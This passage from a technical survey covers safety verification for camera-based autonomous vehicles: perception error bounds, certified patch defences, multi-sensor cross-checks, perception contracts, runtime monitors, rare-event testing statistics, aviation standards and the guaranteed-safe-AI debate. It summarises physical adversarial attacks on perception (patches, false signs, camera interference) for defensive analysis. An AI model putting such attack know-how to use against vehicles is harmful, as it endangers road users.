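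Three of the four cars had what the researchers call spatial memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

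However, spatial memory cannot fully explain the commercial results. The one car without spatial memory resisted all six attacks on it, while the car that two attacks fooled had spatial memory. Differences between the commercial recognition networks and the public ones probably matter too.

Memory also gives no protection against a road patch or the umbrella, because the software keeps track of the lane or the person and only misjudges the position or distance. The closed loop makes these attacks worse because the vehicle's response leads to further errors. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a whole vehicle is always harder to attack than its perception network.

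### Small changes to every pixel

Many robustness proofs for neural networks assume that an attacker can change every pixel by a small amount. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, propose to connect such a proof to a controller in two steps. A program first computes how far the permitted pixel changes can move the network's estimate. A reachability calculation then uses the result as an error bound:

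total error ≤ error without an attack + largest change caused by the attack

The researchers assume that the network is exactly right on unaltered images, so the first term is zero. For a real camera, this term can use up most of the bound. If the gap vehicle tolerates an error of 0.5 m and its camera is already wrong by up to 0.4 m, only 0.1 m is left for the attack.

They tested the two steps on separate examples. In the first, a small network judged whether a handwritten digit was odd or even in 28-by-28-pixel images. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For one version of the network, the output ranged from −0.09 to 1.19, and the largest proven bound on the change in output across 100 test images was 0.29, or 23% of that range. The researchers suspect that much of that figure comes from looseness in the calculation.

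The second example was an electric motor whose speed and current each had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With one of the controllers, the analysis proved the motor safe over a short horizon for estimation errors of up to 0.05, which is 5% of the permitted range, but not for errors of 0.1. The examples use different quantities, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a perception bound of 23% of the range would be far too loose for a controller proved safe only for errors up to 5%. The method does not reduce the network's accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged.

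Even a tight version of this proof would not cover a physical patch. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.28. A patch that turns eight pixels, about 1% of the image, from black to white gives a distance of 2.8. The proof also does not cover strong interference with the camera. *AD²* (2026), a study of end-to-end driving systems, describes electromagnetic signals that add coloured strips to images and sound that blurs them by disturbing the camera's stabiliser.

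### Certified defences against patches

A certified patch defence assumes the attacker can change a small area of the image arbitrarily. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents such a defence for object detectors. It divides the image along many horizontal and vertical lines, covers one side of a line at a time, and runs the detector on the other side. If there is only one patch, some of these partial images exclude it completely. If the detector finds the object in one of them, the patch cannot prevent the detection. A further step merges duplicate boxes without losing the guarantee.

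For a known object in a test image, the researchers can prove that no patch of a given size and shape could hide it, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. The table gives the share of objects with such a proof for one of the two detectors tested, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. Each column gives results for one public collection of test images.

| Position of the patch | VOC | COCO |
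|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 22.5% | 11.7% |

The defence only slightly lowers accuracy on normal images. Average precision, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, fell from 93.9% to 92.6% on VOC and from 69.6% to 68.9% on COCO. At the settings used for the table, the detector found 80% of the VOC objects without an attack, but the proof covers only 22.5% of the objects if the attacker can put the patch anywhere, including on the object.

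A controller needs more than this guarantee provides. In the table, a box counts as a detection if it has the right class and overlaps the object at all. Suppose the gap vehicle again relies on the width of the obstacle's white board. If a patch makes the detected board half as wide, the camera reports 5 m when the true gap is 2.5 m. The detection still counts as correct, but the 2.5 m error is far outside the half-metre bound. The guarantee is more useful for a rule that does not depend on distance, such as staying stopped while there is a pedestrian anywhere ahead. Even then, an engineer would need the proof to hold for nearly all pedestrians and across consecutive images.

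More recent work improves the defences without closing this gap. *CertMask* (2025) uses a more efficient set of masks, and its guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the defence, but it leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. Other defences raise an alarm instead of correcting the result. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guaranteed alarm to images that the network misclassifies even without a patch, which earlier methods could not certify. These guarantees cover labels and alarms, so they also give a controller no bound in metres. Xie and colleagues know of no certified defence for networks that track a single object, like those in the drones.

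### Cross-checks between sensors

If an attacker can falsify the readings of only some sensors, the others can limit the damage. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with control barrier functions. It assumes that the attacker can replace the readings of at most s sensors with any values, and that the errors of the remaining sensors stay within a known bound.

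For every way of leaving out s sensors, the filter checks whether the recent readings of the others could all come from the same motion. If they could, it keeps the corresponding states as possible states. The sensors that are not under attack always pass this check, so the true state is always kept. The filter then permits only inputs that satisfy the barrier condition at every possible state, so it does not need to identify the attacked sensors.

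Suppose the gap vehicle has three distance sensors, each accurate to within 0.1 m, and an attacker controls one of them. The sensors report 4.5, 2.5 and 2.6 m. Two correct sensors can differ by at most 0.2 m, so only the second and third can both be right, and the true gap is between 2.5 and 2.6 m. With only two sensors, reporting 4.5 and 2.5 m, either reading could be false. To stay safe, the vehicle must act on the shorter distance, so an attacker can stop it anywhere by making one sensor report 2 m.

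The resulting bound can be tight enough for a controller to use. If each of the three sensors is accurate only to within 0.5 m, a false reading can agree with a correct one and still make the gap look up to 1 m smaller than it is. A vehicle that acts on the smallest possible gap and aims to stop at 2 m then settles between 2 and 3 m from the obstacle, at most 1 m farther away than intended. This protection requires two extra sensors.

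The safety theorem applies to linear models of motion and assumes that the filter always finds a permitted input. Tan, Sundar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify and that some attacks leave no safe input. In their experiments, the drone stopped whenever the filter found no solution.

The drone had to stay inside a 6 m wide square while the researchers falsified one of its two sets of position readings in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, it left the square in three of the four tests. With the new filter, it returned to the square and stayed there, although it flew more cautiously than necessary in one test. The second set of readings was a copy of the first, altered in software, so the experiments did not test how well two independent sensors agree. The drone's satellite positioning was accurate to about 2 cm, much more accurate than most camera estimates.

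Related work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) deals with attacks on so many sensors that the remaining sensors no longer determine a single state. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the guarantee to nonlinear systems.

The limit on the number of attacked sensors is the hardest assumption to justify. Two cameras that look at the same road patch may make the same mistake, and the filter would treat their false agreement as evidence. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that at most one attack happens at a time and that a laser device can reach only one lidar, but it also notes that a single object designed to escape detection may fool several lidars at once. Sato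 and colleagues add in their lidar study that an attacker could use several laser devices, and that cameras and radars have weaknesses too. An engineer therefore has to show that no single object or device can mislead two sensors before relying on a limit of one attacked sensor.

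## Limiting operating conditions and monitoring the bound

A camera's perception errors may stay within the bound in clear weather but not in fog. Engineers can exclude fog from the operating domain, so that the conformance premise covers only conditions in which it is likely to hold. With perception contracts, they can compute some of the domain's limits from the safety requirement. While driving, the vehicle also has to monitor for fog and other signs that its perception errors have grown too large.

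### Removing conditions until the proof succeeds

Suppose the gap vehicle aims to stop at 2.5 m, so it tolerates errors of up to 0.5 m. Fog density ranges from 0 to 1, and the camera's largest error is 0.2 + 0.6 × density metres. Over the whole range the bound is 0.8 m, and the proof fails because the vehicle could settle at 1.7 m. The engineer removes densities above 0.9, recalculates the bound and tries the proof again. After five such cuts, the density is at most 0.5, the bound is 0.5 m and the proof succeeds.

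*Refining Perception Contracts* turned this procedure into an algorithm in 2023, and Li and colleagues extended it in 2025 with Lyapunov perception contracts. Both versions repeat four steps:

1. Draw random states and environment parameters, run the perception system on the resulting images and record its estimates.
2. Fit a ball of permitted estimates for each state. Regression gives the centre, and quantile regression gives a radius that covers a chosen share of the recorded estimates.
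3. Check whether the vehicle meets its requirement for every estimate in the ball.
4. If it does not, remove some of the conditions and start again.

One nominal condition, in which the vehicle works well, always stays in the domain. The earlier lane-keeping study worked in the opposite order, first deriving the radius from the safety requirement and then measuring how many estimates fell within it.

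For step 3, the 2023 version computes reachable sets and checks that they stay inside a required region. The 2025 version uses a Lyapunov function V, a number that must keep falling until the system reaches a target region. For the gap vehicle, V can be (x − 2.5)²/2. At gaps above 3 m,

dV/dt = −0.5 × (x − 2.5) × (x − 2.5 + e)

This is negative for every error between −0.5 and 0.5 m, so a vehicle that starts further away keeps approaching the 3 m mark.

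Like the earlier contracts, a Lyapunov perception contract M must contain every estimate that the perception system can produce in the domain. Its correctness condition requires V to keep decreasing while the system is outside the target region, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives. When both conditions hold, the real system converges to the target region.

Li and colleagues check correctness by dividing the states into a fine grid and using a tool called CROWN to compute an upper limit on dV/dt in each cell. They check only a region of interest, because elsewhere the perception error can be too large for V to keep falling. The system must also stay in that region. A falling V ensures this only if the region contains every state where V is no higher than its starting value.

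### Safe light for landing and drone racing

Both studies analyse an aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at an angle of 3 degrees and a speed of 10 m/s. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. In the 2025 study, the aircraft has to come within 3.6 m of its reference path. Li and colleagues began with these conditions:

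| Images | Light intensity | Second condition | Nominal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo, a robot simulator | 0.2 to 1.2 | Sun angle, −0.1 to 0.6 radians | Intensity 1, angle 0 |
| Google Earth, Heathrow and O'Hare airports | 0.6 to 1 | Snow level, 0 to 0.4 | Intensity 1, no snow |

For both sets of images, the algorithm found a contract and a smaller set of conditions for which the stability check succeeded.

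The 2023 study used the same Gazebo ranges but required the aircraft to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes along its path. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed many conditions with light intensities below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch close to the nominal intensity, between 0.95 and 1.1, where a sun angle of 0.25 to 0.4 radians caused glare on the runway. At the same sun angles, perception worked reliably at intensities of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim light. Separate limits on light and sun angle would therefore either allow the conditions that cause glare or exclude safe ones.

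The algorithm found no safe domain for a second set of starting positions. Instead, it returned positions and lighting conditions that it predicted would lead to failure, and all 30 landings simulated from them violated the requirement.

In the other case study, a drone with 12 state variables had to fly through a series of gates. The researchers rendered its camera images with a neural radiance field, a model that reconstructs a scene and draws it from new viewpoints. They varied fog and darkness, and after 23 rounds the safe domain was a roughly round region near clear, bright conditions.

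| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share in the data used to fit the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share in new simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights that met the requirement, inside the domain | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Flights that met the requirement, outside the domain | 2 of 10 | 1 of 20 |

The flights outside the domain show that the algorithm did not discard good conditions merely because its proof was too cautious.

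### Conformance for 90% of samples

The definition of a contract requires every estimate to conform, but samples can only support a claim about the share that do. Both papers use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the number of samples. The landing study allowed a 0.1% chance that the measured and true shares differ by more than 1%. This requires about 34,500 samples, and the researchers used 40,000. The resulting claim covers states and conditions drawn from one chosen distribution. Li and colleagues state as a theorem that their algorithm returns a contract that meets the full definition, but that conclusion needs the extra assumption that every estimate conforms.

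The measured 92.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The algorithm sets the radius so that at least 91% of the samples fall inside, which largely explains why the result is slightly above 91%. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the engineer fixes the contract before drawing the samples, but here the same samples determine the radius. Testing the final contract on 34,500 fresh samples would fix this.

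In fresh data from 30 simulated landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The proof therefore covers few complete landings, if any. All 30 aircraft still met the requirement, although one left the computed reachable set. Thirty successes show with 95% confidence that at least about 90% of landings in these conditions are safe, which is far too little assurance for passenger aircraft.

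As with a conformal bound, the average can be high even if estimates rarely conform in some conditions. The overall share would still be 92.4% if no estimates conformed in 5% of the domain and 97.3% conformed in the rest. Engineers could require a higher share in every condition, but the contract would then need a larger radius, and the proof would probably succeed only in a smaller domain.

### Testing an old model in a new environment

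An error model from one airport may not fit another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* combines a safety proof with a measure of how well its assumptions fit new data.

The researchers divide the states into tiles and count how often the perception system returns each range of estimates in each tile. They put a confidence interval around each frequency to allow for limited data. Combined with the controller and the equations of motion, these intervals form an interval Markov decision process. It resembles the Markov chain for TaxiNet, but it leaves open the exact probabilities within their intervals and the exact state within each tile. The program PRISM then computes a lower limit, 1 − β, on the probability that the system meets its requirement, using the worst case for everything left open.

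In the new environment, the researchers again collect estimates at known true states. They use Bayesian statistics to turn the new counts into plausible error distributions for each tile. The share of these distributions that fits inside the old intervals is the confidence that the model is still valid for that tile. If the confidence in the whole model is 1 − γ, then with that confidence the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. An ordinary hypothesis test would show only whether the two environments differed significantly.

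Wider intervals are more likely to fit the new environment, but they also allow worse probabilities, which lowers the level of safety PRISM can prove. Engineers face the same tradeoff when they set the size of an error bound.

In one simulation, an agent had to reach a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. With four new data sets from the original environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments that shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, the confidence was zero, and the agent succeeded in at most 50.5% of runs. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large relative to the tiles, which were half a unit wide. The researchers excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments lay outside the model.

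The method was also tested on Mountain Car with noisy images. The proven probability of reaching the hilltop was 99.91% from two states, but in both states, the car was already near the top and moving at or close to its highest speed.

The overall confidence in these tests is the median over all tiles, so the model may fit badly in almost half of them, including the most dangerous ones. The guarantee holds only if the model fits in every tile. If the model had an independent 99% chance of fitting in each of the waypoint task's 576 tiles, it would have only a 0.3% chance of fitting in all of them.

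The work's conference abstract describes the validation as both offline and online, but the method in the paper works offline because it needs the true states. A vehicle could run it while driving only if another source supplied those states.

### Evidence available while driving

In operation, the vehicle first has to recognise whether it is inside its operating domain. It can calculate the sun's position from the time and its location, but a light intensity of 0.6 in the Gazebo simulator has no fixed equivalent at a real airport. The list of conditions may also be incomplete. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the most important environmental factors, and a domain defined by light and sun angle does not account for a wet runway. The vehicle therefore needs to look for signs of the perception errors themselves.

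A runtime monitor has no access to the true value, so the closest substitute is a second sensor. Suppose the camera's errors should stay within 0.5 m and a lidar is always accurate to 0.1 m. If both are within their bounds, their readings differ by at most 0.6 m, so a larger difference proves that the camera has exceeded its bound. Otherwise, the camera's error could still be as large as 0.7 m, and the controller has to tolerate errors of that size. If the lidar always works at the distances that matter, it would be better to steer by the lidar directly.

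The vehicle's motion provides another check. At 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 cm between readings a tenth of a second apart. If each estimate is off by at most half a metre, the change between two estimates can differ from those 10 cm by at most 1 m, so a sudden jump of 2 m reveals a fault. The check misses a constant overestimate of 2 m, because the estimates still shrink at the right rate.

Some monitors compute a novelty score, a measure of how much an image, or the network's internal response to it, differs from the training data. This can reveal snow or a dirty lens without a second sensor. However, networks can be accurate on unfamiliar images and wrong on familiar ones, so a low score does not bound the error. For example, TaxiNet still misclassified the heading in 24% of the images that the check on its internal values accepted.

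Mitra and colleagues describe monitors that use only the sequence of estimates. At design time, engineers derive the sequences that guarantee safety, and the monitor raises an alarm when the network's output departs from them.

Any monitor can also miss failures. Farn Wang's (2025) FAME system, which combines formal design-time analysis with run-time monitoring, detected 93.5% of the critical violations that a vehicle's perception system would otherwise have made silently, but missed about one in 15.

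### Detection delay and false alarms

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious readings, but the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. At 1 m/s, a half-second detection delay reduces the margin by half a metre.

A simple online statistical test illustrates the compromise. Suppose the camera takes ten readings a second, and each normal reading has an independent 5% chance of giving a score above the monitor's threshold. When the camera fails, every score is above the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm after a chosen number of high scores in a row.

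| High scores required | Detection delay | Distance covered at 1 m/s | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 1,710 per hour |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.3 m | 4 per hour |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.5 m | One in 94 hours |
| 7 | 0.7 s | 0.7 m | One in 37,000 hours |

Real scores are rarely independent. If 5% of scores are still high overall but half of all high scores are followed by another, the five-reading rule produces 56 false alarms an hour, instead of the one every 94 hours expected under independence. The engineer would then have to wait for more readings or find a better score.

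False alarms can be dangerous if each one makes a car brake in traffic. They can also lead developers to add delays, such as Uber's one-second suppression of braking in Tempe, during which the car travelled about 18 m.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, recommends triggering the intervention before the safety margin runs out, with allowance for delays in sensing, computing and actuation. For the gap vehicle, the margin beyond 2 m has to be at least

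error bound + speed × (detection delay + reaction delay) + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

Let the top speed be 1 m/s, the detection delay 0.5 s, the reaction delay 0.1 s and the braking rate 2 m/s². The margin is then 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 1.35 m, so the vehicle must aim to stop at 3.35 m. It then stays safe after a camera error of any size, provided the monitor detects every error above 0.5 m in time. At a top speed of 10 m/s, the margin would be 31.5 m.

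The calculation covers only one failure. If the vehicle restarts after an alarm and the camera fails again, the vehicle can lose the same distance a second time, and it cannot reverse to regain that distance. So another sensor or a person has to confirm that the gap is large enough before the vehicle restarts.

### A fallback that works without the camera

An alarm helps only if the vehicle can then do something safe without the faulty estimate. The gap vehicle can stop. A car on a motorway may need to find the hard shoulder first, which is difficult if its camera has just failed. A landing aircraft cannot stop, so in the 2023 landing study, an aircraft that leaves its permitted region has to break off the approach, which it can do only while it has enough height and speed to climb away.

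*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives the example of a robot carrying a mug. If a monitor blocks its planned movement, the robot can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. The engineer must therefore prove that a fallback is available throughout the operating domain, including at the end of the detection delay. Backup controllers used with barrier functions follow the same principle, but they still need a bounded state estimate. After a camera failure, that estimate must come from other sensors or from the last trustworthy reading, with an error bound that grows as the vehicle moves.

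*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two levels of fallback for automated vehicles. Several AI models perceive the surroundings in parallel, and a monitor compares their results. At the first level, if one model's results differ from the others', the system excludes that model and continues with the rest. The second level is a separate path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms.

If the simpler path uses the same camera, it adds little protection when the sun shines into the lens. *Physical AI* warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can disable both the monitor and the fallback, and recommends testing the safeguards together as well as separately. For the gap vehicle, such a test could freeze the camera image and delay the lidar data at the same moment while the vehicle is at full speed, then measure where it stops.

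## Does the method close the perception gap or move it?

Operating limits and monitors make it more likely that a camera's error stays within the assumed bound, but they do not prove that it does. Critics can therefore object that the method proves only the easy part of the safety claim, because it assumes that the bound holds.

### The objection, step by step

The proof requires conformance in every state and environment of the operating domain, but proving conformance would require a formal description of real images, which nobody has. Tests cover only the conditions that engineers sample, so they cannot show that every image conforms. Engineers therefore have to assume conformance, and the safety of the real vehicle is only as certain as that assumption.

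The method's developers largely agree. Astorga and colleagues write that conformance "cannot be formally proven". According to Hsieh and colleagues, proving that a simple replacement covers the real perception system is at least as hard as verifying the neural network itself. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes "a fundamental gap" between such proofs and the validity of their assumptions once the system is in use.

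Suppose an engineer estimates a 1% chance that the gap vehicle's camera will ever make a dangerous error, and a 0.1% chance that the controller is unsafe even when errors stay within half a metre. Proving that the controller is safe within that bound removes only the 0.1% risk. But engineers can badly misjudge that risk. For example, the rule that aims to stop at 2 m looks reasonable and works with perfect perception, but a constant overestimate of half a metre makes the vehicle cross the line.

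### What engineers gain by moving the assumption

The new assumption concerns one or two numbers instead of a whole image, so an engineer can plot the error against the car's position. However, the number of conditions that can make the assumption false has not shrunk. Low sun, worn paint or a truck's shadow can each push the error outside the bound, so the engineer still has to sample all of them.

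The bound also comes from the safety requirement, so it separates dangerous errors from harmless ones, which an average accuracy figure cannot do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) similarly concludes that accurate predictions from learned models of the consequences of actions do not alone establish safety, because errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

The assumption that a network meets its contract is also precise enough for one realistic image to disprove, unlike a vague claim such as "the camera is reliable". Astorga and colleagues suggest using the contract as a target for attack software, which would search for an image that makes the network violate it.

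After a failure, the contract and a record of the true gap help the engineer find the cause. If the vehicle crosses the 2 m line even though every error was within half a metre, the fault lies in the controller's proof or the motion model. If the camera was off by 2 m, the engineer has to improve the camera.

### Is perception error like friction?

Defenders of the method can also reply that every proof about a physical system assumes a model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make this argument about AI safety in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Any strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a model makes those beliefs explicit. Astorga and colleagues' theorem already assumes that the car never skids by more than a stated amount, so an assumption about the camera may seem no worse.

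Mass and friction, however, have properties that make assumptions about them easier to trust. An engineer can weigh a fully loaded car, and with the same braking force a car that is 10% heavier needs 10% more distance to stop. For friction, the stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × friction coefficient × 9.8 m/s²)

At 20 m/s, the formula gives a braking distance of 26 m for a friction coefficient of 0.8 (typical of a dry road), 51 m for 0.4, and 204 m for 0.1 (typical of ice). Friction can change abruptly where ice begins, but the formula still gives the braking distance for any coefficient.

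Perception error has no comparable physical limit, so the software can report a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 3 m. A small change in the scene, such as a lane marking leaving the picture, can cause a large error, and an attacker can design a pattern that causes one. Retraining the network can change its errors across all inputs, whereas a software update does not change the car's mass. The car can check its predicted deceleration against a measurement, but it cannot measure its perception error without knowing the true value.

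Some parts of the perception map resemble friction, in that engineers can bound their errors from physical quantities. Geometry limits the rounding error of the camera that measures the white board, and the vehicle's speed limits the error that an image delay can cause. Engineers know of no such limit for a learned network's response to an unfamiliar image. The comparison with friction therefore shows that a proof may reasonably rest on an assumption, but it does not justify equal confidence in the assumed bound on perception error.

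### Three million trials without a violation

Without a physical limit, most of the evidence has to come from tests. The calculation by which 59 runs without a violation support a violation rate below 5% also works for much rarer violations. If the trials are independent, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001), or about 3 million

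If one violation occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without a failure. One can conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of doing the same. Reaching 95% confidence would take 3 million failure-free miles. They also warn that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars, in which case the earlier miles would no longer represent later ones.

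A camera that takes ten images a second produces 3 million images in 83 hours, but neighbouring frames share the same light, stretch of road and dirt on the lens, so they are not independent trials. Suppose the 83 hours consist of 500 ten-minute drives, and the conditions on each drive determine whether all its images violate the bound or none do. The engineer then has 500 trials instead of 3 million. If there are no violations, the engineer can claim that at most 0.6% of drives violate the bound, which is 6,000 times the rate of one in a million.

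Weaker correlation also matters. A standard formula for the effective number of independent samples is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of images per drive and ρ is the correlation between images from the same drive. With 6,000 images per drive and a correlation of only 0.01, the 3 million images are worth about 49,000 independent ones. The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only a rough guide for rare violations.

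Counting whole drives is safer, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* similarly treats whole trajectories as its independent samples. Three million half-hour drives take 1.5 million hours, which a fleet of 1,000 cars could complete in about six months at eight hours a day. Every car would need a reference sensor to supply the true values, and the mix of drives would have to match future use. After retraining the network, the engineer would need new evidence. Rerunning the new network on the recorded images could supply part of it if the new estimates do not change the route much.

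Even after a successful test, a service that makes a million drives a day could have one violation a day. The unit of the claim also matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a small chance of error at each step accumulates over many steps. At ten images a second, a violation rate of one in a million per image guarantees only a 96.5% chance of an hour without violations.

### What aviation and road-vehicle standards require

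Aviation authorities require more severe failures to be less likely. For one category of vertical take-off aircraft, European rules allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and one minor failure in a thousand, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Showing by testing alone that catastrophic failures are this rare would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

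Engineers can reach a failure rate of one in a billion hours by combining independent components. If two sensors must both fail to cause an accident, each needs a failure rate of only about one in 32,000 per hour, which 95,000 failure-free hours can support. But this moves the difficulty to showing that the sensors fail independently. If fog blinds both sensors once in a million hours, the combined failure rate is at least one in a million per hour, however good each sensor is otherwise. Showing directly that shared failures occur less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours.

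The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the agency's rules for large aircraft. The rules include a "no-single-failure requirement", under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A camera whose errors alone could crash the aircraft would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, even if the camera had an excellent test record.

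The FAA also makes exceptions where nobody can determine a probability. For example, evacuations happen for too many different reasons to calculate how often evacuation equipment will fail when passengers need it, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Perception presents a similar problem, since nobody can list all the scenes a camera will capture. But a landing camera is a weaker candidate for an exception because it would have to work on every flight, while an aircraft rarely needs its evacuation equipment.

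For conventional aviation software, authorities generally require a rigorous development process instead of a failure probability. This approach does not fit learned networks well, and Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), acknowledges that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. EASA asks for evidence that the system works within a declared operating domain, for representative data, and for monitoring after deployment. It also suggests that authorities ask how test evidence connects to the safety assessment. A perception contract supplies that connection because it states which errors the rest of the system tolerates.

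The detailed rules are still incomplete. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a working group on AI standards for aviation, lists its machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft targeted for publication on 31 December 2026.

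In the mailing-list discussion *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (2023), safety engineers disagree even about whether a learned model has a failure rate. A fixed network normally returns the same estimate for the same image. The randomness comes from which images it receives, so a failure rate describes the network together with its operating conditions. The rate can change when the vehicle moves to another city, even if the software doesn't.

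Road-vehicle standards divide the problem differently. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of a system that functions as designed, such as a working camera that misjudges a distance in glare. It requires developers to search for hazardous situations they do not yet know about and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard requires a mathematical proof that a camera's error stays within a bound for every possible image.

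### Unproved, unprovable and untestable

The objection that nobody can prove conformance can mean different things. A mathematically precise claim is unproved if nobody has yet found a proof or a counterexample. For example, some cells in the emergency braking study are unresolved only because the researchers had not analysed them. More computing time may settle such cases.

A claim can also be precise and true but unprovable. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verification system that never certifies a false claim has a complexity limit above which it cannot certify an AI system's behaviour, even if that behaviour complies with the policy. The paper measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the behaviour.

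Mathematics alone cannot prove conformance, however powerful the verifier, because conformance is a claim about real cameras and streets.

Most error bounds are testable, meaning that some observation could count against them. The table separates the mathematics behind each kind of bound from the claim about the world that engineers have to test.

| Basis of the guarantee | What mathematics can prove | What engineers must assume about the world | What would count against it |
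|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness and dense data | A bound between tested states, given the slope limit | The error never changes faster than the limit | A steeper change between two states |
| Conformal prediction | The chosen coverage, given exchangeable runs | Future runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs | Far more misses than the chosen rate allows |
| Model of camera and scene | A bound for every image the model can produce | Real images are close enough to modelled ones | A real image far from all modelled ones |
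| Confusion matrix | The probability of an accident, given the error rates | The rates stay the same and errors do not persist | Long runs of misses |
| Limit on attacked sensors | Safety while at most s sensors give false readings | No attack reaches more sensors | One object that misleads s + 1 sensors |

The claims in the third column are unprovable but testable, some more conclusively than others. A single counterexample refutes a bound on every error, but no finite number of successes confirms it. A finite sample can support a claim about a violation rate, but only for the distribution the sample represents. Exchangeability with future drives is harder to check because those drives have not happened yet. Whether the limit on attacked sensors holds depends on what attackers will invent, so passing tests against every known attack is weak evidence for it.

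An error bound can't be tested if its operating domain is vague. Suppose an engineer claims that the error stays below half a metre "in normal conditions". If the camera fails in glare, the engineer can call glare abnormal, and can do the same after the next failure. To prevent this, the engineer has to state the domain's limits before the test, in terms that someone else can measure. Narrowing the domain after a failure is legitimate, but the narrower claim needs new tests.

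The method therefore verifies how the vehicle behaves when perception error stays within a stated bound, but it moves the perception gap into the assumption that errors on real images stay within that bound. Engineers can narrow this gap by controlling the environment. They can list and measure most of the things that affect the image in a warehouse where every obstacle carries a board of known width under fixed lighting, but not on a public road.

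### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same question divides researchers who want proofs about much more general AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. In closed-loop verification, the equations of motion and the error bound together act as the world model.

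"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator reaches only level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited reaches level 3. By this standard, an image generator such as the GAN for the taxiing aircraft is a weak basis for a guarantee, even if the verification contains no errors.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, wrote that its advocates mostly believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal allows specifications to include probabilities of harm and does not depend on a 0% failure rate. The reply corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but a claim that the probability of harm is small still needs evidence. For a camera, the rare-event arithmetic shows how much evidence such a claim can require.

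Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct at both 20 and 45 degrees. Likewise, an error bound contains the real error without predicting its value. Ammann also recommends run-time monitors that switch to a backup controller when observations contradict the model.

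Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called it "risible" to claim that models can contain all real behaviour and still be informative. Hatfield-Dodds added that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

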